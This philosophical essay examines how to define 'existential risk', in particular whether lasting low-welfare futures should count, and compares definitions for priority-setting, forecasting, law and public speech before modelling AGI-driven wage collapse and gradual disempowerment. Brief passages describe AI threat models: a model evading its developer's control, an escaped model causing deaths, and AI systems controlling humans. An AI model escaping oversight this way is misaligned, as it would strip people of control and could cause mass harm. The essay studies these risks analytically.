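Chalmers thinks that words can matter. Whether a killing is called "murder" affects what a court will do, and whether an interrogation is called "torture" affects how people regard it. Even if everyone agrees about exactly what the interrogators did, what to call it may be a serious practical question.

"Existential" has a similar force, because people who take existential risks seriously tend to treat them as especially urgent. If the term excludes low-welfare futures, researchers and funders may overlook them. Vredenburgh's complaint about the habits of AI safety debates suggests she had effects like this in mind. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would be to declare it over. Here, doing so too early would favour whichever definition people already use.

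David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that two people who use a word with different meanings can still have a substantive disagreement, because each is also promoting a view about how people should use the word. They call such an exchange a metalinguistic negotiation. When one person calls permanent misery an existential catastrophe and another denies that it is one, they may be arguing about whether such misery deserves the attention that the term attracts.

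Chalmers can accept much of this, but he would ask the two people to state their disagreement directly, as a question about whether governments should try as hard to prevent permanent misery as they do to prevent extinction. The advantage is that the answer can't depend on a definition. Plunkett and Sundell's account better explains why people keep arguing about a word after someone has distinguished its meanings. If the word already influences budgets and laws, a new phrase with the right definition may have much less effect. Chalmers makes the same point about marriage, noting that a new term such as "civil union" could cover some of the legal roles for same-sex couples but lacked the social power of the old word.

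Vredenburgh's comment needs little interpretation of this kind, because she openly presented her view as a proposal and gave a reason for it instead of relying on an existing meaning of the word.

### The precedent of "AI safety"

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply conceptual engineering to a related term, "AI safety". They compare three conceptions of the field. The Safety Conception includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering. They argue that many researchers endorse something like the Safety Conception when asked for a definition, but in practice exclude work on bias, privacy and misinformation.

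They choose two purposes for the concept: to explain what unites the research that people already regard as central to AI safety, and to help reduce the harms that AI systems cause. They judge the Safety Conception best for both.

They object that, for the first purpose, the narrower conceptions divide research arbitrarily. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training data contained, so it makes little sense to put these problems in separate fields. The Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, which many people consider central to AI safety.

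On the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one conception. The community that follows the Safety Conception ranks projects by the harm they can be expected to prevent. The other two give low priority to some projects before considering how much good they might do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community would probably prevent the most harm. They add that it would still put work on catastrophic risks first if that work prevented the most harm, although they suspect it would not.

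This second comparison assumes that a community with a wide definition will rank projects well. If it does, it will do better than a community that excludes some projects in advance. But researchers might spread their money too thinly, or favour problems that are easier to measure. Other fields can also do the work that a narrow definition excludes from one field, though the definition may affect which experts governments consult.

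The example is still a useful model for defining existential risk, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini state their purposes first and test each conception against them. Their conclusion is harder to apply to existential risk. If we wanted the concept to help reduce all harm to humanity, the same reasoning would lead us to include every such harm, and we could no longer use the term to distinguish the worst outcomes. A case for including low welfare needs a more specific purpose, such as identifying outcomes that would ruin most human lives for many generations.

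### Changing the subject

Peter Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original philosophical problem. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) point out that this worry applies to any proposal to give an existing word a new meaning. Suppose someone asks how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, and has extinction in mind. A forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a separate 3% chance of a persistent low-welfare future, and answers 8%. This is correct on the welfare-inclusive definition, but the person was asking about extinction, which the forecaster thinks has a 5% chance.

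Carnap replied that many traditional problems arise only from the confusions of ordinary language, so losing them matters little. This is a good reply to someone who asks whether AI will "destroy" humanity without having decided what would count as destroying it, but not to someone who clearly means extinction.

Cappelen offers a different defence in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*. He argues that people can keep discussing the same topic even when what a word refers to has changed. People who now apply "family" to different groups than earlier speakers did can still disagree with those speakers about what families are. Their discussions share a topic because of a continuous history of use and the interests of whoever is interpreting them. Someone worried about how their descendants will live might therefore regard extinction and lasting misery as one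 topic, while a biologist studying the survival of species might not.

Philosophers disagree about this explanation. Cappelen reports that Sundell and others, including Haslanger, think a topic stays the same because the word keeps the same function. He replies that someone may want to change the function itself. Sawyer, in *The role of concepts in fixing language*, argues that nobody can explain the continuity of a topic without appealing to concepts, which Cappelen's theory leaves out. Huetter-Almerigi (2024), in *Do you value topic-continuity?*, questions the moral assumptions behind Cappelen's insistence on continuity.

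While this debate continues, a forecaster can report both probabilities, such as 5% for extinction and 8% for extinction or persistent low welfare. This answers the original question as well as the new one, and it lets readers see where the subject has changed, if it has.

### Control over meaning

A further objection comes from Cappelen's own work. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his book *Fixing Language* quotes his statement that conceptual engineering is "a process we have little or no control over". If he is right, choosing a definition of existential risk may seem pointless.

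Cappelen bases his pessimism on how words get their meanings. The meaning of a word depends partly on its history, which nobody can change and much of which nobody can know. It also depends on a vast number of uses by other people over a long time. Even if we knew all these facts, we would not know how they combine to fix what the word refers to.

Schroeter and Schroeter (2020), in *Inscrutability and Its Discontents*, reject the claim that reference is so mysterious, and argue that Cappelen's most radical conclusions lose their support without that claim. Cappelen replies that he only needs to claim that history and other people's usage are largely outside our control, not that we are completely ignorant.

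For most purposes, we can choose a definition without controlling what a word means in English. Researchers can state what a term covers in a particular paper, and readers can interpret the results accordingly. Chalmers argues that even for social projects, changing how people use a word is usually what matters. If everyone applies "marriage" to same-sex couples, it hardly matters in practice whether some theory of reference implies that the word keeps its old meaning.

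But changing how people use a word is difficult too. Chalmers says he has occasionally succeeded with technical terms in small academic communities, but that such attempts fail much more often than they succeed. "Existential risk" began as a technical term, but politicians and journalists now use it as well. Many of them will probably take it to mean the risk of extinction, whatever definition a paper adopts.

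A new phrase such as "extinction or lasting misery" would reduce this confusion. Chalmers notes that new terms are clearer but harder to spread, while old terms bring their existing prestige and associations. Those associations are a disadvantage if the main aim is to report a probability accurately, but an advantage if it is to draw attention to a neglected danger.

### Contested values and strategic definitions

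Usefulness depends on a purpose, and people disagree about which purposes matter. A definition that includes a thousand bad years followed by a billion good ones is of little use to someone who wants to maximise the total value of the future, but it may be the most useful one available to someone who cares most about preventing human misery. Carnap did not think a shared framework could settle such choices, because the question of which concept to adopt arises before anyone has adopted one.

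We can often agree that a definition serves a purpose without sharing that purpose. For example, someone who rejects totalism can still see that a value-based definition helps totalists choose between policies. This makes much of the evaluation less controversial, but it does not settle which purpose the shared term should serve. That choice is partly political, as we would expect from Plunkett and Sundell's account.

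Two people can accept the same value-based definition but classify a future differently because their values differ. Avoiding words like "value" and "welfare" does not solve this problem, because even an extinction-only definition must specify which successors count as humanity.

People can also abuse the freedom to choose a definition. Bruenig (2023), in *Dropping a Subscript*, recalls arguments about what it means to "support the troops", in which each side seemed to think that defining the phrase to fit its preferred policy was a good argument for that policy. Similarly, a campaigner could widen "existential risk" to produce a more alarming probability, and an AI company could narrow it to produce a reassuring one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that AI developers could use a narrow conception of safety to appear responsible while resisting effective regulation, a practice known as safety-washing.

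Bruenig, like Chalmers, proposes replacing the disputed term with numbered ones. This prevents people from using a definition in place of an argument. Suppose someone argues that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is enormously valuable, because extinction would prevent trillions of good lives. They then count a thousand years of low welfare as an existential risk, and conclude that a tiny reduction in the chance of that outcome is just as valuable. But the first claim was about losing almost the entire future, and humanity might recover after the thousand years. If they had used "catastrophe₁" in the first claim and "catastrophe₄" in the second, it would have been obvious that the second doesn't follow from the first.

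Few people outside philosophy use numbered terms, and headline writers would almost certainly leave them out. Forecasters can still make it harder to choose a definition strategically by publishing their definition, and their reasons for it, before they estimate the probability.

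## Which definition suits which purpose

The table below matches definitions to five uses of "existential risk", which Cappelen and colleagues did not do. Its last column is for people who use no single definition and report extinction, loss of autonomy, lasting misery and other outcomes separately. Modelling a threat means working out, step by step, how a disaster could happen and what could stop it.

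| Use | Extinction-only | Loss of potential | Welfare-inclusive | Separate outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting global priorities | Weak: ignores outcomes that may be about as bad | Strong for people who want the greatest total value | Useful as a second test: reveals human misery that a high total can hide | Good, though someone still has to weigh the outcomes against each other |
| Forecasting | Good: the clearest criterion, though no survivor could check it | Weak: people who expect the same events can give different answers | Fair, if measurable signs stand in for welfare | Best: readers can see what each probability refers to |
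| Modelling threats | Fair: gives a definite end point, but misses routes that stop short of it | Weak: the outcomes have too little in common | Fair: adds a neglected outcome, but mixes it with others that have different causes | Best: each outcome has its own causes and safeguards |
| Writing law | Weak: clear, but far too late to trigger any duty | Weak: no court can measure lost potential | Weak: no court can wait a thousand years | Best, if the harms are countable, such as deaths and injuries |
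| Speaking to the public | Good: listeners understand it at once | Weak: many listeners will think of extinction | Fair if the speaker mentions misery, misleading otherwise | Best in a report, too long for a slogan |

Separate reporting does well mainly because it postpones comparing how bad the outcomes are, but a funder with a fixed budget has to compare them.

### Setting global priorities

Suppose a foundation can reduce either the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points or the chance of a permanent tyranny by 0.1 points. If it counts only extinction, it will choose the first project. But if the tyranny would be half as bad as extinction, the second project would prevent five times as much expected loss. This is the main argument for a broad definition. Greaves adds that analysts need a term that covers all such outcomes so they can discuss them.

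Schuster and Woods (2021), in *Endgame Philosophy*, object that even Bostrom's broad definition excludes too much. Bostrom classed world wars and plagues as endurable because humanity recovered from them, and genocides as local. He wrote that even the worst such events are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. In 2013 he included a graph of world population and pointed out that the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust are barely visible on it. Schuster and Woods reply that this reduces humanity to a population figure and ignores what happened to the victims. They also argue that people who commit genocide are trying to permanently remove a way of being human from the world, which could itself count as a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

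They add that existential risk researchers have neglected a large body of work on genocide. In March 2020 they found 7,166 papers on genocide in the Scopus database, compared with 100 on human extinction.

Part of this objection is about tone. Bostrom could agree that a genocide is among the worst things people have done and still observe that humanity as a whole survived it. The classification does harm only if funders treat everything outside the top category as unimportant, which the remark about ripples seems to encourage. A welfare-inclusive definition would not satisfy Schuster and Woods either, because if it requires at least nine in ten people to live badly for a thousand years, it still excludes every war and genocide in history. Their objection is an argument for judging each disaster by the harm it does, without first asking whether it belongs to a special class.

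Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, reaches a similar conclusion from a very different starting point. Arepo cares about the total value of the long-term future and recommends reserving categories for things that differ in kind, like plants and animals, rather than in degree, like mountains and hills. Extinction fits this rule well, but low welfare doesn't, because it comes in degrees. Arepo thinks we should ask how long humanity will last separately from how well people will live.

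Arepo also argues that permanent dystopia adds little to the category of early extinction. Ord expects any dystopia to end eventually, and thinks that humanity would then be more likely to decline further than to flourish. People confined to Earth would die out much sooner than people who had settled space. On this reasoning, most of the lost value comes from humanity's early end rather than the poor quality of life before it. Like the case for ignoring long declines that end, this argument works only if we add up value over an immense future.

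### Definitions that build in an ethical view

A definition can also settle ethical questions that people ought to debate openly. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) make this objection to Bostrom's and Ord's definitions and to those based on expected value. They trace all of these to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, which values the exploration of enhanced or artificial forms of life; total utilitarianism, which requires us to maximise total wellbeing; and strong longtermism, the view that, in some situations, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the far future.

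Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's definition puts two very different futures in the same class, one in which a nuclear war soon kills everyone and one in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years but make no major technological progress. They doubt that many people would regard both as worst-case outcomes. Philosophers also don't generally share the total utilitarianism underlying the definition. In one survey, only 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes it.

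Ord's definition seems more neutral than Bostrom's, because he leaves the question of what humanity's potential is to a future "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion that he wants humanity to hold after reducing existential risk to a low level. Cremer and Kemp object that we can't tell which risks threaten our potential until we know what it is. They concede that some dangers, such as an asteroid strike, would remove plausibly good options on almost any view, but they expect much less agreement about anything other than extinction. They even see an advantage in Bostrom's openness, since readers can notice and reject his explicit commitment to technological maturity but may overlook the same assumption behind the word "potential".

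The welfare-inclusive definition is less exposed to this objection because it doesn't require a view about space settlement or enhanced minds, and people with very different ethical theories agree that a life of hunger and pain is bad. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers might begin by describing dystopias that most theories of value would tell us to avoid. A world in which nearly everyone's life is worse than nothing is a good candidate. The definition still builds in some ethical assumptions, since it requires a zero level and a theory of welfare. Counting only extinction also involves a judgement if funders then use the count to allocate money.

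Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four parts. Two are ethical: whether extinction would be bad, and how good or bad different forms of society would be. The other two, what could cause global catastrophes and what could cause extinction, lend themselves more to scientific study. This division would separate the scientific question of how likely a low-welfare future is from the ethical question of how bad it would be.

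### Purely descriptive definitions

Greaves considers whether a definition could leave out evaluation. The fact that we discuss existential catastrophes because they would be so bad doesn't mean that the definition has to mention badness. She calls a definition purely descriptive if it uses no evaluative concepts, and finds that the only existing definitions of this kind are those based on extinction. The word "premature" in these definitions may still suggest a judgement about how long humanity ought to last, but a fixed date could replace it.

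Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to her that a descriptive definition might have advantages. Some scientists avoid evaluative language and might be more willing to discuss existential risk if its definition contained none. A descriptive definition also works differently when people disagree about values.

Greaves doubts that either point is decisive. Scientists can study a particular event, such as an AI system making a regime permanent, in neutral terms, even if they chose to study it because it would be terrible. As for disagreement, people with different values might agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they would be, or agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. She does not think either situation clearly makes discussion easier. For forecasting and law, however, agreement on which events qualify seems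 better, because people who disagree about ethics can still check the same forecast or apply the same rule.

She does see a use for definitions that are partly descriptive. We can replace or supplement the terms of an evaluative definition with a description of the cases we think matter most in practice. Her requirement of permanence, which rules out the powerful sadist, is an example. We could also require that the catastrophe be irreversible or that it result from badly managed new technology. Each addition focuses attention, but makes the definition narrower and more complicated. Each also depends on the values and expectations of whoever adds it, so others may think it picks out the wrong cases.

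A persistent low-welfare future could be defined descriptively, for example as one in which at least nine in ten people are undernourished, enslaved or without basic medical care. Applying this definition would not require a theory of welfare. But like a subsistence threshold, it would sometimes be a poor guide to how well people live. For instance, it would leave out people who are well fed and free but in constant despair.

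### Forecasting

A forecast is most useful when people can later check whether it came true. This requires observable criteria, which a loss-of-potential definition lacks. Suppose two forecasters both see a 30% chance that AI systems will govern the world while humans live in comfort, and expect a good outcome otherwise. One thinks the AI-governed world would be worth 20% of a good future, and the other thinks 80%. If a loss of half the value counts as an existential catastrophe, the first forecaster reports a risk of 30% and the second reports zero. They seem to disagree about AI, although they assign the same probabilities to the same events.

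Cremer and Kemp argue that before different researchers can repeat the same assessment, a definition must specify how much potential or expected value humanity must lose, how likely it must be that the loss is permanent, and how probable an outcome must be to count as an existential risk. Otherwise, they argue, whether a risk counts depends on whether the person judging it shares the original researcher's assumptions.

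Extinction is a clear criterion, but, as Schuster and Woods complain, nobody would be left to verify it. Someone who predicts every year that humanity will survive can never live to see the prediction fail, so a perfect record is weak evidence of good judgement. Schuster and Woods are wrong to suggest that this problem applies to everything Bostrom counts as existential, since people could observe a permanent tyranny while living under it.

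Survivors could observe persistent low welfare, but no forecaster can wait a thousand years to see whether it lasts. In practice, forecasters would have to predict nearer, more measurable signs, such as the share of people who are undernourished in 2100, and separately estimate how likely the condition is to persist. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a society's failure to recover by a given date doesn't show that it never will. A claim of permanence needs evidence about why recovery would remain impossible.

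Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes. Extinction means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. Irreversible collapse means that humanity permanently loses the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose their influence over civilisation's long-term direction and any realistic way of regaining it, though they might be healthy and prosperous. Each outcome gets its own probability, with a stated period and criteria.

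Forecasters need to be careful when combining these probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance of avoiding each outcome. Multiplying the three figures gives a 72.9% chance of avoiding them all, but this is correct only if the outcomes are independent. If all three always occurred together, the chance would be 90%, and if no two could occur together, it would be 70%. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against multiplying. Their list omits low welfare, so it would not cover a future in which people keep their institutions and influence but live wretchedly. Forecasters could add low welfare as a fourth outcome without changing the other three.

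### Modelling threats

Separating the outcomes is even more useful for modelling threats, because evidence for one disaster may not be evidence for another. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an argument for extinction has to explain why everyone would die, even though people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. An argument for irreversible collapse has to explain why survivors could never rebuild. Disempowerment might not involve a disaster, since people could gradually hand over decisions until they couldn't take them back. An argument for a persistent low-welfare future has to explain why people who survive can't improve their lives.

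There are, however, practical reasons for researchers to concentrate on extinction. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examine 29 directions for technical research and ask how each might reduce the risk of extinction. They give two reasons for not taking on global catastrophes more broadly, "relative concreteness, and agreeability". They argue that discussions in computer science are more focused when people have a definite outcome in mind and agree that it is important. They find it morally compelling to think about other global catastrophes that AI might cause, but also very speculative.

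Concreteness is the better reason to define existential risk by extinction rather than by low welfare. It is clear what extinction would be, even if the ways AI might cause it are as speculative as the ways it might cause misery. Agreement that the outcome would be bad is a weaker reason. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, about a third of participants did not think extinction would be bad, and it is hard to believe that as many would be indifferent to a thousand years of hunger.

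Research that focuses on extinction can still address other harms. Critch and Krueger note that many principles for preventing extinction also apply to other global catastrophes, and they include the economic displacement of humans and "human enfeeblement" among their hazardous social conditions. But if displacement left billions of people poor without causing extinction, a researcher who models only extinction would have to count that outcome as a success.

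Vredenburgh recommends monitoring society for this kind of gradual damage and testing its resilience, much as central banks use stress tests to check whether banks could withstand a sudden shock. Anyone who designs such a test must first decide what counts as failure. If only mass death counts, a society could pass even if most of its members became destitute.

### Writing law

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an expert assessment of such risks. The Act, as quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues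 (2024) drew the same distinction in the assessment, which they carried out at RAND, a research organisation.

Low welfare therefore can't be an existential risk under the Act, however bad it is or long it lasts. It could be a global catastrophic risk, since a worldwide fall to subsistence would surely set civilisation back. A slow decline is harder to classify because the definition refers to events or incidents. A U.S. Senate version of the bill put global catastrophic and existential threats under a single definition. Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and emerging technologies, but not lasting poverty or oppression.

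The Act asks officials to study risks, so vague wording does little harm. Laws that impose duties on companies need more exact thresholds. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

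*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, adds that the harm must come from a single incident. Covered scenarios include help making weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

Low welfare alone can't meet this threshold. Suppose AI systems gradually push wages so low that a billion people go hungry. Far more than 50 of them would die, but not in a single incident. If a model instead escaped its developer's control and caused an accident that killed 51 people, that would meet the threshold, although the total harm would be much smaller. A sudden event that reduced people to misery could also qualify, but only because of the deaths, injuries or damage it caused.

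This suits the law's purpose. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and in some cases within 24 hours. Such an incident involves death, serious injury or loss of control, or a material risk of one of these. A company can tell when the 15 days begin only if there is an event with a date. It can also count the people injured, but it can't measure the welfare of future generations.

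The causal link between a company and the harm matters too. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares with the Californian law required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. This would be very hard to show for a decline in welfare caused by thousands of companies adopting AI.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to including low welfare. Its definition of systemic risk refers to foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Widespread misery would involve several of these effects, though the definition does not mention welfare or require the effects to last. This suggests that a legislature could address low welfare without defining it, by naming harms that officials can already identify, such as hunger, illness and forced labour.

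### Speaking to the public

In ordinary English, a war is existential for a country if it could destroy the country, not if it would only slow its growth. Arepo complains that the technical term departs from this. Under the technical definition, a civilisation could last until the end of the universe and still suffer an existential catastrophe, because its people were much less well off than they could have been. So could a civilisation that lived happily on Earth until the Sun died but never settled space, even if nobody noticed anything wrong.

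Greaves has some sympathy with this complaint, but thinks it shows only that the broader concept should ideally have a different name. She also suggests replying that something does fail to exist in these cases, namely a flourishing future for humanity. That reply might satisfy a philosopher, but few newspaper readers would think of it themselves. Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, and Cremer and Kemp report that the media have repeatedly presented this estimate as the chance of extinction.

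Public statements about AI have avoided the problem by using plainer words. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading researchers and heads of AI companies signed it. Because the statement mentions no other outcome, people could sign it without agreeing about potential, autonomy or welfare.

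Two appeals from 2025 were broader. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, released that September, included mass unemployment and systematic violations of human rights among the dangers. In October the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its introduction lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom, dignity and control to possible extinction. Neither appeal explicitly describes a future of persistent low welfare, but both name things that would make people's lives go badly. Most readers can understand lists like these without learning a technical term.

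### Two meanings of "doom"

People who give a figure for P(doom) often don't say whether they mean death or lost potential. *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, is named after the motte-and-bailey, a debating tactic in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a more modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that AI probably won't cause an existential catastrophe as Bostrom defines it, and the modest one is that it probably won't bring doom in the everyday sense.

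Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, a 60% chance that AI systems will take almost all the resources humanity could ever reach but leave people to live comfortably in the Solar System, and a 35% chance that humanity will keep a large share of those resources. The forecaster's P(doom) is 5% if doom means everyone dying, but 65% if it also includes the drastic loss of humanity's potential. Someone who hears the 5% figure and assumes Bostrom's definition will greatly overestimate the forecaster's optimism.

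Defenders of the wider definition argue that humanity could settle much of the universe, so it would be a great loss if AI systems made this impossible. They also want the term to remind people of the distant future when they make decisions about AI now. Others reply that most people judge a future by comparing it with the present. By that standard, they argue, people living comfortably in the Solar System have lost nothing they ever had, and it is absurd to class their situation with the violent death of everyone.

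A comment on the post attributes the disagreement partly to discount rates, which measure how much less people care about the future than about the present. The first people to work on existential risk had unusually low discount rates. After the release of ChatGPT, many people with higher rates joined the debate and began using P(doom) differently. If this is right, clearer definitions would prevent misunderstandings but not end the disagreement, since the two groups care about the future to different degrees.

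Many people in both groups would probably regard a persistent low-welfare future as doom. Those who compare the future with the present would find it much worse than the lives most people now hope for, and those who care about potential would object to it if it were permanent. In this respect, the welfare-inclusive definition is closer to everyday ideas of doom than a definition that classes a comfortable but limited future as a catastrophe.

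## How humans could survive advanced AI but live badly

Whether low welfare adds much to the risk from AI depends on how people could survive advanced AI and still live badly for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues find this hard to imagine. Their argument, which they call a "naive model", has four steps:

1. There are three possible futures: humans and AI systems coexist peacefully, humans control AI systems, or AI systems control humans.
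2. Peaceful coexistence and human control would hardly ever lead to long-term low welfare.
3. If AI systems control humans, long-term low welfare seems to require that the AI systems intend it.
4. Competition gives AI systems a reason to seek power over people, but no particular reason to keep them miserable. If competition for resources led AI systems to push people down to subsistence, it should also lead them to push people below subsistence, and then everyone would die.

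Humans might be able to keep control of AI systems only by spending so much that they have barely enough left to live on. Rival states might keep AI systems that cost more to guard than they produce, if each state needed them for defence and none could safely give them up first. Otherwise, it is hard to see why anyone would keep such systems.

The rest of the argument treats humanity as a single party. Humans would still control AI systems if a dozen people gave the orders and everyone else had to obey, and humans could coexist peacefully with AI systems while most people had no income.

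### Rule by a small group

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a totalitarian state today needs people to staff its police and army. These people may refuse orders or allow a coup, so the government can't do too much harm to the population they come from. The state also needs workers to tax, which gives it a reason to educate them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the need for public education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations.

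Advanced AI could remove the checks that ordinary people place on rulers. Autonomous weapons could carry out orders that soldiers might refuse, surveillance systems could detect a rebellion before it began, and taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on workers. Similarly, rulers of states that live on oil revenue can already buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they depend less on everyone else.

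This explains how a tyranny could last, but not why people under it would live badly. A ruler who doesn't need his subjects' labour has no reason to work them to exhaustion. If the economy were a hundred times its present size, 1% of output would be enough to give everyone today's average income. Misery would have to come from something else, such as an ideology, a wish to punish opponents, or indifference. Many regimes have had such motives, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that those which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they relied on people. A regime that could rely on AI instead might not collapse.

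The second step of the naive model therefore seems too optimistic. Human control prevents lasting misery only if the people in control are reasonably kind or have to answer to everyone else. In Greaves's case of Secret Lock-in, for example, humans are in control, but they are dictators who use AI to make their rule permanent.

Some of these tyrannies would already count as a loss of autonomy. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc interprets *AI Survival Stories* as requiring only that extremely powerful AI systems be responsible for the loss to some non-trivial degree. On this reading, the loss would count even if a human dictator used those systems to control everyone's lives.

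### Wages below subsistence

Low welfare could also arise under peaceful coexistence, without a tyrant or a hostile AI system, if most people could no longer earn a living. In a competitive market, employers pay a worker roughly what one more worker adds to output. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as technology that can replace humans in all work. It uses a standard formula for total output:

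Y = A L<sup>a</sup> K<sup>b</sup> W<sup>c</sup>

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. One more unit of labour therefore adds *a* × Y / L to output, so wages fall whenever labour grows faster than output. AI systems that can do every human job count as extra labour.

In the table, today's wage is 100 and a worker needs at least 10 to survive. The exponents are 0.5 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.2 for land, and the amount of land is fixed.

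| Change from today | Wage | Total output compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times the labour | 3 | 32 times |
| 1,000 times the labour and capital | 25 | 251 times |
| A million times the labour and capital | 6 | 63,000 times |
| A million times the labour and capital, and technology 20 times as productive | 126 | 1.3 million times |

In the first row, AI systems multiply much faster than the factories and railways they work with, and wages collapse. More capital raises wages, but with a million times as much of both labour and capital, wages are again too low to live on because land is scarce, even though the economy is 63,000 times as large. Better technology can reverse the fall in wages.

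Epoch AI thinks technology could keep wages up for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10<sup>129</sup>, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, land and energy limit output again. Laws that protect human workers could delay the fall in wages, as could customers who prefer to deal with people.

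Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if AI systems are better at every job, everyone can gain when people specialise in the jobs where they are least far behind. Epoch AI accepts this but points out that people can gain from trade and still not earn enough to eat.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the period before full automation. At first, automation raises wages because the economy becomes more productive. Beyond a certain point it lowers them, and they collapse as the economy approaches full automation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation, which lowers wages, and capital accumulation, which raises the value of the tasks people still do. If automation is too fast, wages can fall even if some jobs always remain. Slowing automation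 could therefore help workers considerably, although society would give up a growing share of its output.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages. He assumes that computing power will keep growing without limit and that AI systems will be able to do any work if they have enough of it. A person who does a job frees computing power for other uses, so their work is worth whatever that computing power can produce elsewhere. If replacing a nurse for a day takes computing power that could otherwise produce goods worth $200, the nurse's work is worth $200 a day. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI, but that labour's share of total income would fall towards zero, with almost all income going to the owners of computing power.

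The two models differ mainly in whether anything essential stays scarce. In Restrepo's model, doubling computing power eventually about doubles output, so the value of each unit of computing power doesn't fall. In Epoch AI's model, fixed supplies of land and energy make each further unit less productive. Scarcity seems more likely to matter over thousands of years, the period relevant to a persistent low-welfare future. Even on Restrepo's assumptions, the average wage could be high while people whose skills take little computing power to reproduce earn very little.

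### Ownership and transfers

Low wages need not mean low incomes. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) presents a model in which wages fall to zero as AI capital grows, and people live on wealth transfers, taxes on that capital, and a basic income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while most people become much better off, partly because of investment income. They wrote for Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation, but their arithmetic is sound. In the third row of the table, 0.1% of output is 63 times what the world produces today.

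Even this amount might not rent enough land. Rent on land makes up 20% of output in the example, so renting a tenth of all land costs 2% of output, however large the economy is. With 0.1% of output, people could rent only 0.5% of the land. That might be enough if better technology let them grow far more food on each field. Because what people can afford depends partly on their share of total income, a tiny share of an enormous economy may buy plenty of software but very little land.

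People who own no land or shares would depend entirely on transfers. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) warns that without redistribution or wider ownership, the loss of human jobs would lead to social instability and a collapse in demand. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which the widespread use of AI leaves people unable to afford what they need to survive. Because no single AI system causes this outcome, preventing it depends largely on managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

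### Gradual disempowerment

Whether people would keep receiving transfers is a political question. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies therefore need people as both workers and customers. If AI systems replaced people in most roles, institutions could keep working while gradually ceasing to serve human interests. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment.

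Humans could end up living badly even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human soldiers and officials falls behind its rivals. Companies that profit from automation can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

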